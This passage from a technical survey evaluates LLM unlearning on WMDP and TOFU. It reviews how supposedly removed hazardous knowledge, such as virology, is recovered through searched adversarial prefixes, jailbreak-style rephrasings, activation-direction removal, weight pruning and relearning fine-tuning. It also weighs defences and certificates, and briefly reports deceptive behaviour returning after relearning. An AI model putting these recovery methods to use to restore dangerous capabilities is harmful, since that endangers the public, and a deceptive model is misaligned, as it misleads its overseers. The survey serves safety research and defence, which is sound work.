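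The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model leaked the answer after each of five unlearning methods. The WMDP test used 100 biology questions, and the TOFU test used 400. IdkNLL and IdkDPO both train a model to reply "I don't know".

| Method | WMDP, asked directly | WMDP, after search | TOFU, asked directly | TOFU, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | 32 | 93 | 0.5 | 22 |
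| IdkDPO | 28 | 69 | 0 | 22 |
| NPO | 25 | 60 | 4.75 | 36.25 |
| SimNPO | 22 | 33 | 2 | 60 |
| GradDiff | 21 | 31 | 0 | 8.25 |

The WMDP results are hard to interpret. If ten prompts each produced an independent guess among four options, at least one guess would be right 94 per cent of the time. A model that knew no virology could therefore leak on nearly every question if small changes in wording changed its choice of letter. Similarly, GradDiff's low figure might mean only that its choice of letter seldom changes. A good control would be to search just as hard for a prompt that produces a particular wrong answer. If that search succeeded as often, the 93 per cent would not be evidence of knowledge.

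TOFU is a better test here because the model has to write the answer. But the program that writes the prompts also has access to the hidden answer, so its prompts could contain hints. Running the same search on a model never trained on TOFU's fictitious authors would show how often that happens. For SimNPO, the leak doesn't depend much on adapting the prompts, since 1,000 repeated samples with a fixed attack prompt had already exposed 45.25 per cent of the answers.

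A real attacker doesn't have the answers in advance. Łucki and colleagues used a search that avoids this problem, although it needs the model's weights. They used only six WMDP questions to find a single short prefix meant to work with any question. The prefix raised the RMU model's score on the biology questions from 29.9 to 53.9 per cent. It is too short to contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the answers must have come from the model.

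Li and colleagues had reported that RMU resisted a search of this kind. Łucki and colleagues explain that RMU adds noise to the model's activations, which makes the standard search algorithm fail but does not remove the knowledge. The search worked once they adjusted the algorithm, so RMU had passed the earlier test because of a fault in the attack.

### Reading and editing the activations

With access to the weights, an evaluator can skip the prompts and look at the activations. Łucki and colleagues compared RMU and NPO with ordinary refusal training, for which they used direct preference optimization (DPO). All the scores are for WMDP biology:

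| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from earlier layers | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Searched prefix | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting selected weights | – | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Removing one direction per layer | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Training on five forget-set examples | – | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

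Reading answers from earlier layers means converting activations partway through the model directly into a prediction, skipping the remaining layers. This test detects knowledge that the model computes and then suppresses in its last layers. RMU nearly passes it. However, the test can't detect knowledge that remains in the weights but that unlearning prevents the model from using.

Editing the model can test whether hazardous knowledge remains after unlearning. Łucki and colleagues measured the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations, which gave one direction for each layer. When they removed those directions while the RMU model was running, it scored 64.7 per cent, as well as before unlearning. These directions are far too few to hold the missing answers, so RMU must have left the knowledge in place and masked it with a signal that is easy to remove. Deleting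 0.9 per cent of the RMU model's weights, which is very unlikely to add knowledge of virology, also raised its score to 54.0 per cent.

NPO resisted most of these edits best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But NPO also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1 to 52.1 per cent, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1, so some of NPO's resistance may be due to general damage to the model.

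Li and colleagues proposed RMU for closed models, whose users can't edit activations. But refusal training resisted most of the white-box attacks in the table about as well as RMU or better, so a developer planning to release the weights would have gained little by choosing RMU instead.

If a model passes the editing tests, its hazardous knowledge is not behind any of the kinds of barrier the evaluator tried to remove, but it might still be behind a more complicated one.

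### Further training

A tester can also train the model further, as anyone with the weights could. In this relearning test, training on five examples from the forget set raised the RMU model's score to 62.4 per cent. The test is the hardest one for current methods. It is also the most disputed, because training can add knowledge as well as uncover it. If a tester trains a model on a paper about rebuilding viruses and the model then answers questions on the subject, the paper may have taught it the answers.

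*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this objection to both fine-tuning and prompting, and recommends that evaluators add as little new information to the model as possible. The objection applies to prompting because, as Qiu and colleagues describe, some testers paste a book summary or other background into the prompt to see whether the model produces the rest.

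To address the objection that further training may teach a model the answers, evaluators can choose data that can't contain them. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the data not directly answer the test questions. *BLUR* (2025) supplies relearning data for four benchmarks, graded by how closely it relates to the forget set. Łucki and colleagues trained on ten examples from the retain set, which has no overlap with the hazardous material. The RMU model's score rose to 61.6 per cent, a gain of about 400 correct answers. The refusal-trained model's score rose to 57.0 per cent and the NPO model's to 52.7. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely.

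### Separating recovered facts from newly taught ones

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) provides a more systematic control. Deeb and Roger define removal with an example. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model is trained on that fact and unlearning then removes it, the final weights should not differ predictably from those the same process would have produced had the year been 1949. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

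Nobody can compute how much unlearned knowledge remains in a large model's weights, so researchers test for it. They randomly divide a list of independent facts, such as the dates of unrelated events, into two parts, T and V. The developer applies unlearning to both. The attacker then trains the model on T and tests it on V. Learning the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, but it can undo a general tendency to hide such facts. Any improvement on V should therefore come from knowledge that was already in the weights.

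In the main experiments with Llama 3 8B, T had 628 facts and V had 157. Some facts were the years of twentieth-century events, others came from MMLU, and others came from WMDP. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP first, because some of its questions test skills and others depend on the same facts. They tried GradDiff, RMU, and training on wrong answers, and calculated

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same training.

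For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method that kept general accuracy within 5 per cent of its original level. The attack still recovered much of the knowledge of the dates after much stronger unlearning with RMU had reduced accuracy on the retain set to 25 per cent.

The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means the unlearned model scores 52.8 per cent after the attack. Excluding the 25 per cent expected from guessing, the attack recovered 27.8 of 35 points, or 79 per cent, which is still most of the knowledge.

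To check that training on T does not itself teach the facts in V, Deeb and Roger made up a list of names and birth years and trained a model on part of it. The model had never seen any of the list before, and its best score on the rest was 31.2 per cent, only slightly above guessing. They also fine-tuned a model on these birth years and then unlearned them. After unlearning with GradDiff or training on wrong answers, the attack's recovery rate was below 35 per cent, close to the 28 per cent that guessing alone would give if the original model scored 90 per cent. The recovery rate stayed high after RMU.

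Facts that a model learned in fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Models learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so a method that resists relearning on TOFU might fail on virology that a model learned from the web during pretraining. However, Deeb and Roger tried only one dataset of facts learned in fine-tuning.

They also tested whether the attack works on a model that hides individual facts. They stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to hide some birthdays and keep giving others. The attack raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35 to 83 per cent, which shows that it can find knowledge known to be in the model.

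A model could still pass the test without having forgotten anything, for example if each fact remained hidden in a different part of the network. The test also can't cover skills such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with others. An attacker probably needs some skills of this sort to build a virus.

### Defences against relearning

Several groups have tried to make unlearning survive further training. Rosati and colleagues tested ten existing defences by training the protected models on WMDP biology material at five learning rates, or step sizes. They counted how many training steps the models took to exceed 60 per cent accuracy.

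The table covers three of the five rates. RepNoise replaces the activations for harmful text with noise. TAR (tampering attack resistance) directly targets fine-tuning attacks. For models that did not reach 60 per cent, the table gives the score after 510 steps.

| Defence | Score before attack | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 93 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps |
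| RMU | 25.9 | 55.8% | 40 steps | 23 steps |
| NPO | 28.2 | 50.6% | 66 steps | 46 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 46.8% | 40 steps | 33 steps |
| TAR | 29.0 | 30.7% | 126 steps | 66 steps |

An evaluator who had tried only the lowest rate would have concluded that TAR worked, but it failed after 126 steps at the next rate in the table. All ten defences failed at at least one of the five rates. Deeb and Roger had similarly defeated RepNoise after an extensive search over training settings.

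Some of the gain in this experiment probably came from learning new material, since even the unprotected model rose from 48.2 to over 60 per cent. The number of steps is therefore more informative than the final score. At the highest rate, the RMU model needed 23 steps and the model with filtered training data needed 126, which suggests that RMU had left a good deal of knowledge in the weights.

Rosati and colleagues' own defence, SpecDef, makes further training unstable. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. SpecDef might change these numbers to 20,000 and 0.0003, so the output is still six times the input. But for an input of 1, a training step that adds 0.001 to the second number now changes the output by 20, instead of 0.002 before SpecDef. Training at ordinary learning rates therefore wrecks the model, and training at rates low enough to avoid this has almost no effect.

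Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a model that another method had already unlearned. With a multiplier of 10,000, training broke the model at all five learning rates before it relearned the material. Scores on general tests changed by no more than about one point, even with much larger multipliers. But they prove that an attacker who understands the change can undo it, and that the work required grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that slow training down. SpecDef may prevent accidental relearning or stop an attacker with little expertise, but it removes no knowledge.

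### Unlearning in the minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look for the reason that relearning is so fast. When a model reads the forget set, its activations vary a lot along a few directions that many texts share, called dominant components. They vary only slightly along many other directions, the minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90 per cent of that change. They derive an approximate rule for each direction,

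share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time an attacker has reversed 99 per cent of the change along the first, the attacker has reversed only about 4.5 per cent along the second. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear, so the numbers are only a guide.

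Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the average activation and the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so training acts mainly on the minor components. A developer can add MCU to RMU or to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. Another addition, CIR, removes dominant components from the weight updates.

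Xiao and colleagues tested these combinations on Llama-3.1-8B using Deeb and Roger's split of facts, so the results are less open to the objection that the attack taught the model the answers. The original model scored 64.0 per cent in biology and 57.6 per cent in cybersecurity.

| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
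| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1 | 57.5 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The last row shows an impressive result. After the attack, the model's biology score was barely above guessing, and its MMLU score was 64.5 per cent, compared with 65.1 for the original. On the dates of historical events, the same combination scored 30.9 per cent after the attack, while MLP Breaking alone scored 51.5.

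MCU accounts for only part of the improvement. On its own, it lowered the relearned WMDP scores by between 0.7 and 3.8 points. With MLP Breaking, CIR cut the relearned biology score from 58.8 to 29.7 per cent, and adding MCU lowered it by another 3.3 points. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after relearning, which in cybersecurity fell from 17.0 to 5.7 points when they added MCU. About half of that reduction came from the model with MCU starting at a higher score.

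The evidence for the explanation is stronger than these small differences suggest. The relearned biology score was 26.4 per cent when the researchers removed the dominant directions, 29.3 when they removed the same number of middle-ranking directions, and 29.7 when they removed random ones. The difference in cybersecurity was larger. MCU also reduced the gap on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. But the result depends on how many directions are removed, and the relearned biology score was 36.7 per cent with two and 24.3 with four. Rosati and colleagues' test of ten defences did not include MCU, which appeared later, and Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreak prompts to later work.

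*RepSelect* (2026) describes another defence, which resists both relearning and prompts that contain five worked examples. In its evaluation, an attack designed with knowledge of the defence recovered less capability than ordinary fine-tuning did. This is a useful check, although someone else might devise a better attack.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a defence called BECON to NPO. After training on 60 examples from the forget set, the model scored 63 per cent on WMDP biology with NPO alone and 36 per cent with BECON. Because the examples came from the forget set, this result can't show whether BECON removed knowledge or only made the model slower to relearn it. Slower relearning may be enough for a safety team if an attacker gives up.

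### The attacks and the budget

A small increase in an attacker's effort can change whether a model passes a test. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) gives an example from a different use of unlearning, stopping a model from deceiving. After ten relearning examples, the unwanted behaviour appeared in 2.2 and 3.3 per cent of cases in two runs. After 25 examples, it appeared in 88.3 per cent, so an evaluator who stopped at ten would have approved the model.

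Xiao and colleagues' formula also implies that an attack's success depends on the attacker's effort. If it held exactly, an attacker who trained for 100 times as many steps would reverse 99 per cent of the change in the minor component as well. They argue that this would not happen in practice because the training signals along minor components tend to cancel out, but longer attacks are needed to test this.

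An attack may also fail because it could not have succeeded against any model. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the learning rate, the training algorithm and the data in relearning attacks on TOFU. With stochastic gradient descent, a common training algorithm, the attack recovered nothing from any model, and with another algorithm, Adafactor, it ruined them all. Neither result shows which model had forgotten more. The researchers therefore discarded every setting in which no model recovered much and compared the defences on the remaining eight. They also attacked a retrained reference model, which never had the knowledge, to measure how much the attack itself teaches.

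A model can also appear to resist relearning because unlearning has damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a relearning attack to 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after WMDP unlearning. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points and a variant of RMU regained 30. Some others regained little, but only because unlearning had already destroyed their general abilities. A relearning score therefore means little unless the evaluator also checks that the model still works.

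No evaluator can try every prompt, edit and training run, so a test can only establish a minimum for what an attacker could recover. Barez and colleagues warn that focusing too much on a few measures leads developers to neglect other ways the model could fail. Whether the minimum is informative depends on the attacker. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch, since no defence of the weights would stop them. For a closed model without a fine-tuning service, an attacker may realistically be limited to searching a few thousand prompts. For an open-weight model, attackers can keep trying for years and use methods invented after the tests. An evaluator who reports a pass should therefore state the attack's access, data, learning rates and number of steps, and show that the same attack recovers hidden knowledge from a model known to contain it.

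## What passing one kind of test says about the other

A developer may need separate tests to satisfy the woman and the safety team, because passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other. A model that matches one trained without any virology can still be better at virology than that model, and a model that withstands every attack can still retain the influence of the papers that taught it virology. Whether matching models are equally bad at virology depends mostly on whether they match in their outputs or in their weights.

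### Equal outputs from unequal weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, gave output matching the best possible chance. They trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on the English alone, which makes it the topic-filtered model for Korean. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both English and Korean text, by minimizing

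Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w)).

Here p(w) is the probability that the English-only model gives to the next token w, q(w) is the copy's probability for it, and the sum runs over all tokens. The sum is 0 only if the two models give every token the same probability. It fell almost to 0, so an auditor comparing the models on such texts would have found practically no difference.

The researchers next trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. At every rate, the copy learned Korean much faster than the English-only model. The same happened in arithmetic, with addition and subtraction as the retain set and multiplication and division as the forget set.

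To check whether copying alone makes a model quick to learn Korean, Lee and colleagues trained a third model, which started from random weights, to copy the English-only model in the same way. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The first copy's head start therefore came from its earlier Korean training, whose effects remained in its weights although its predictions no longer showed them.

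A tiny model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer for an input of 1 is 10. If a = 0, the model always outputs 0, so no input can distinguish a version with b = 5 from one with b = 0.1. One training step on half the squared error for that example, at a learning rate of 0.01, adds 0.01 × 10 × b to a. The output for an input of 1 then rises to 2.5 in the version with b = 5, but only to 0.001 in the version with b = 0.1.

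Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data, while virology makes up a tiny fraction of a web corpus, so a model might keep less virology to build on. But the effect also appears without any attempt at unlearning. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that learned one language and then switched completely to another, as some internationally adopted children do. Judged by their behaviour, they lost the first language, and their accuracy was 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for models that had known only one language. But their internal activations still differed from those of single-language models, and they relearned the sounds of the lost language faster than models without the early exposure.

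Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantization. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Z. Zhang and others as evidence that quantization can reveal supposedly forgotten content. Many unlearning methods change each weight only slightly, and rounding can cancel these changes. The result of an output test therefore applies only to the exact weights that the auditor tested.

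### High forgetting scores and adversarial prompts

Two models that answered every possible prompt alike would be equally safe from an attacker who can send prompts but cannot access the weights. But real audits use only a fixed list of questions. A Microsoft Research blog post from November 2026, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, drew attention to this gap, using figures from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026).

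The researchers taught TOFU's fictitious authors to a Llama model with 3 billion weights, then made it unlearn two of them, who are covered by 40 of TOFU's questions. They measured forget quality, which is the p-value from TOFU's comparison of the unlearned model with one that never trained on those two authors. A second language model then rewrote the questions in eight styles, such as role play, false claims of authority and sentences to complete. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. AltPO, one of the four unlearning methods, trains the model to prefer a plausible alternative answer.

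| Method | Forget quality | Attack success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 |

The attacks' measured success rates were almost as high on the unlearned models as on the original, but the threshold of 0.2 is lenient. One of the researchers checked ten answers without seeing their scores and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. When asked what one author's parents did, the SimNPO model answered that they were an architect and a journalist. This scored 0.739, although the correct answer is a florist and a game developer. All three RMU answers in the check scored between 0.189 and 0.214, so a slightly different threshold could have changed RMU's success rate considerably.

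Gupta and colleagues also give no attack score for a model that never trained on the two authors. Their main example of a leak is the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which the SimNPO model gave correctly as Kuwait City. A model that had never trained on him might well guess the same. Other leaks are much harder to explain as guesses. The AltPO model generated the statement that he had won the Prix Goncourt, and the NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how another author's parents had shaped his style. Some of the facts were clearly still in the weights, but the table doesn't show how many.

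The high forget quality is partly due to the small sample. TOFU's test measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions of truth ratios. The p-value drops below 0.05 only if that gap reaches about 30 percentage points with 40 questions, or about 10 points with 400. SimNPO still scored 0.984 when it unlearned 20 authors (400 questions), which is much stronger evidence, but Gupta and colleagues attacked only the models that had unlearned two authors.

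Even a test with a large sample could miss leaks, because the truth ratio is based on the probabilities of a few prepared answers to plainly worded questions. *Leak@k* (2025) points out that most evaluations that let the model write its own answer take only the most likely one. If the model starts on the true answer one time in a hundred, such an evaluation will miss it, but a user who asks 200 times has an 87 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. After producing the first sensitive word, the model also assigns higher probabilities to the ones that follow.

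*Divergence Decoding* (2026) applies the repeated-sampling test to a retrained model as well, a control that the Microsoft study lacks. It finds that a distilled version of its own unlearning method leaks about as much on TOFU as the retrained model does. A method can therefore pass an output comparison and also resist an attack, at least when the attack consists only of repeating the same question.

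Resistance to one attack doesn't predict resistance to another either. Rybak and colleagues compared NPO with SimNPO. On WMDP biology, the two methods had similar scores before the attack and similar relearning curves after it, but an automated prompt search exposed nearly twice as many answers with NPO as with SimNPO. On TOFU, the search exposed more answers with SimNPO, although the usual forgetting scores were again broadly similar.

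### From a certificate to a limit on attacks

Equivalence in the weights is a much stronger property, because every attack starts from the weights. A certificate of unlearning uses ε and δ to limit how far the distribution of the unlearned model U can differ from that of the reference V, and we can derive a limit on every attack from this.

Suppose the attacker downloads the model, trains it further, edits its activations and asks it questions, and a judge then decides whether the attack succeeded. Apart from the released model, the procedure uses only the attacker's own data and random choices. Fix those for the moment. Every possible model then either falls to the attack or survives it. Call the set of models that fall O. The certificate covers every set of models, so

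Pr[U is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[V is in O] + δ.

This is true for each way of fixing the attacker's random choices, so it is also true on average over them:

success rate on U ≤ e^ε × success rate on V + δ.

The derivation is an instance of a general rule that if a certificate covers the models, it also covers anything computed from them. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) states this rule for any two random variables.

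Suppose an attack succeeds on the reference 10 per cent of the time, and δ is small enough to ignore. If ε is 0.5, then e^ε is about 1.65, and the attack can succeed on the unlearned model at most 16.5 per cent of the time. If ε is 5, the formula gives 1,484 per cent, so it does not limit the attack's success rate.

The certificate also works in the other direction, with U and V exchanged. Applied to failed attacks, it gives a second limit:

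success rate on U ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − success rate on V − δ).

The lower of the two limits applies. For an ε of 5 and a success rate of 10 per cent on the reference, the second limit is 99.4 per cent, which is hardly better than nothing. The table gives the lower limit in per cent, again ignoring δ:

| Success on the reference | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 99.3 |
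| 10 | 11.1 | 16.5 | 27.2 | 99.4 |
| 50 | 54.8 | 69.7 | 81.6 | 99.7 |

Like the certificate, the limit covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also applies when an attacker tries a thousand methods on one model, because together they count as a single larger attack, although that attack will also succeed more often on the reference. The limit holds for average test scores too. If models trained without the forget set averaged 30 per cent on WMDP after a relearning attack, then with an ε of 0.5 the unlearned models could average at most 49.5 per cent after the same attack.

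The success rates are averages over training runs as well as over attacks. A rate of 10 per cent might mean that attacks on every reference model succeed one time in ten, or that one training run in ten produces a model on which attacks always succeed. A developer releases one model, and the certificate doesn't show whether that model is unusually vulnerable. The limit also doesn't apply to attackers who kept a copy of the old model, since they have information that doesn't come from U.

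A failed adversarial test can refute a certificate. If a relearning attack succeeds on 90 per cent of unlearned models and 10 per cent of reference models, e^ε must be at least 9, so ε is at least 2.2. Hsu and colleagues include relearning time, accuracy and membership inference among the measurements that an auditor can compare between unlearned and retrained models. Lee and colleagues' copy would probably fail a comparison of relearning times, although it would pass one based on predictions.

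Hsu and colleagues warn that a certificate can give false assurance about slightly altered inputs. On CIFAR-10, more than 7 per cent of the forgotten pictures showed what they call residual knowledge, meaning that the unlearned model recognized altered versions of the picture more often than the retrained model did. Two separate retraining runs would also disagree about some altered pictures. Hsu and colleagues also prove that altered inputs can distinguish a particular pair of models more clearly than ε implies, with a probability of 2δ / (1 − e^(−ε)). If ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.00001, that probability is about 1 in 20,000. The warning therefore matters very little for methods with a tight certificate, but a good deal for other methods.

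Certificates are hard to get in practice. Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all the proofs for approximate removal were designed for models such as classifiers and don't carry over directly to generative ones. Existing certificates for language models cover small added parts, not what the model learned in pretraining.

### When the reference has the capability

The limit compares the unlearned model with the reference, so it is useful to the safety team only if attacks on the reference usually fail. If the developer retrains from scratch, leaving out only the virology paper, ε and δ are both 0, but the reference was still trained on the rest of the literature. An attack that succeeds on the reference 95 per cent of the time will succeed on the unlearned model just as often.

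Even if an unlearned model matches a reference model trained without the topic, a user can reintroduce the knowledge in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning* (2024). They divide knowledge into basic facts and concepts built from those facts. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer who removes every trace of tigers will still want the model to understand cats and zebras, so the model keeps everything it needs to understand a definition of a tiger. If a user then explains that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again.

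Their second example is closer to the safety team's problem. A developer retrains a model without any document that mentions bombs. A user then describes a substance with certain properties, without using the word "bomb", and the model infers the rest from the chemistry in its remaining training data. No unlearning method can do better than this retrained model, which never saw the documents and still fails. They conclude that a developer who wants to control what a model does must also filter prompts and answers. They expect filters to be imperfect too, since whether a question is harmful may depend on its context.

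The argument relies on examples rather than experiments, and it leaves open how much information the user must supply. Someone who pastes a complete protocol into the prompt gets help understanding it but already had the protocol. If unlearning forces an attacker to find the right papers first, it has made the attack harder. Explaining what a tiger is takes one sentence, while explaining how to rebuild a virus might take many papers and the ability to choose among them. The argument becomes stronger, though, as models get better at learning from long prompts.

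The prompt counts as part of the attack in the formula. If pasting a review article into the prompt raises the success rate on the reference from 10 to 60 per cent, the limit at an ε of 0.5 rises from 16.5 to 75.7 per cent.

A tester who puts information in the prompt must separate what the model learned from the prompt from what it recovered from its weights. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) describes a conversation in which the user states two true facts about a forgotten TOFU author and then asks about a third. Among the seven methods tested, SimNPO showed no remaining forgetting after this single exchange. The user did not supply the answer, so this looks like recovery from the weights, but two facts can also give away part of a third because TOFU's questions about one author overlap (some ask what the parents did, and others how those jobs influenced the books). Holding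 the same conversation with a retrained model would show how much of the answer the two facts give away.

Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to content regulation and explicitly exclude privacy. If a user types the woman's diagnosis into a prompt, the model can discuss it even if her post had no influence on the weights. Such a prompt can defeat the safety team's purpose without affecting hers.

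### A topic is larger than a deletion request

A certificate for a whole subject would also have to cover far more documents than a deletion request does. The number matters because certified methods use random noise to hide the distance between the original model and a retrained one, and under the Newton update that distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of deleted records, as long as they are a small share of the data.

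Suppose that deleting some number of records moves a model by a distance of 1, and the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. With a δ of 0.00001, the single-step formula for noisy fine-tuning gives an ε of about 0.48. An attack that succeeds on 10 per cent of reference models can therefore succeed on at most about 16 per cent of unlearned ones. Deleting ten times as many records moves the model by about 10, and the same noise then gives an ε of about 5.3, which makes the limit on the attack's success too high to be useful. The developer would need ten times as much noise to restore the original limit, and even the original amount ruins a large network.

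Exact unlearning has no ε that could grow, but sharding saves almost no retraining because a subject's documents are scattered through the corpus. Under either method, the guarantee would still hold even if the model learned virology from a textbook missing from the developer's list of documents to delete.

### Auditing the deletion in a model unlearned for safety

Suppose the safety team's model resists every attack the testers can think of. This doesn't show whether the woman's post still influences the model, because no virology question would involve the post. It may not even show whether the papers the team used for unlearning still influence it.

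Lee and colleagues note that researchers who want to remove a capability usually collect examples of it, which need not come from the model's training data. If the forget set shares no document with the training data, removing it from that data changes nothing. The original model is already the model that deletion should produce, so there is no deletion for an audit to certify.

Such an audit would count successful safety unlearning as an error. RMU and NPO make the model respond to F very differently from before, while the reference responds exactly as the original did. A membership test might give an AUC far below 0.5, because the model now predicts F worse than comparable texts it never saw. A deletion auditor should reject that result, even though it would please the safety team.

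A developer often doesn't know which papers were in the corpus, because copies and extracts circulate under other names. An auditor should therefore establish what the model was trained on before comparing it with anything.

If the forget set was never in the training data, the difference between the original and unlearned models measures the departure from retraining equivalence. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested how easily that difference can be detected by training simple classifiers to recognize, from a model's answers or its internal numbers, whether it had undergone unlearning. They used RMU and NPO as the unlearning methods, with WMDP as the forget set and MMLU as the retain set. The classifiers could be more than 90 per cent accurate even when the prompts were unrelated to the forgotten material, and larger models were easier to recognize. A classifier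 trained on one RMU model generally worked on other models.

If a detector is wrong 10 per cent of the time about each kind of model, and those rates hold across training runs, then ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2, for a single answer. Using several answers together would usually raise that minimum. Ordinary fine-tuning may also leave recognizable traces, so these figures don't isolate the effect of unlearning. That doesn't matter for the audit, because a retrained reference wouldn't have undergone unlearning.

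Revealing what a model has unlearned is more harmful than revealing that it has unlearned something. Chen and colleagues found that output signals can also show whether a given text belongs to the forget set. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tested this on 258 models unlearned with four methods and, in the best case, identified members of the forget set with 99 per cent accuracy. RMU's poor resistance to membership inference on TOFU fits this pattern. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) shows that traces can also reveal which person or subject a developer unlearned, and roughly which questions.

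Traces of this kind threaten the woman's privacy, and Deepak and colleagues add that they can reveal a developer's internal policies. This matters to the safety team because the topics a model has conspicuously lost show what its developer considers dangerous. Shumailov and colleagues similarly note that when a model refuses to give one recipe but not another, the user learns which recipe is harmful.

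Adversarial tests for the woman's diagnosis would be more relevant to her than tests for virology knowledge. If neither prompts nor further training on other patients' records recovers the diagnosis, she has some evidence that the model lost it. The rest of her post, including its wording and the other things the model learned from it, might still influence the weights.

### One method scored on both kinds of benchmark

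Researchers usually evaluate a method on either TOFU or WMDP. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on both, and on MUSE. Its method, GUARD-IT, changes the model's activations while the model is answering and leaves the weights unchanged.

Before deployment, the developer sorts the documents in the forget set into clusters by topic and records the model's average activation for each cluster and for the retain set. When a user asks something, a small separate program measures how similar the question is to each cluster. If no cluster is similar enough, the model answers normally. Otherwise the system takes the average activation p of the matching clusters and removes the part that points the same way as the retain set's average r:

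v = p − ((p · r) / |r|²) × r.

The system scales v to the usual size of an activation, subtracts a fraction α of it from the model's current activation h, and rescales the result to h's original length. Suppose r = (1, 0), p = (3, 4) and h = (3, 4), which has length 5. Then v = (0, 4), which becomes (0, 5) after scaling. With α = 0.2, the system subtracts (0, 1) from h to get (3, 3), then rescales that to about (3.54, 3.54). This turns the activation away from the forgotten topic without changing its length, so the later layers still receive inputs of the usual size.

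On TOFU's task of forgetting two authors, GUARD-IT's forget quality was 0.77 for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 0.92 for one with 3 billion, far above the benchmark's threshold of 0.05. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent, close to guessing, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.9 to 58.1 per cent. RMU did slightly worse on both, with scores of 28.2 per cent on WMDP and 57.5 per cent on MMLU.

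GUARD-IT achieves these good scores with the original model's weights unchanged, which makes it an extreme case of matching outputs without matching weights. Anyone who holds the weights can switch the system off and recover the original model without any training. Turani and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method only for closed models. The provider also has to protect the stored activations, because they come from the forget set.

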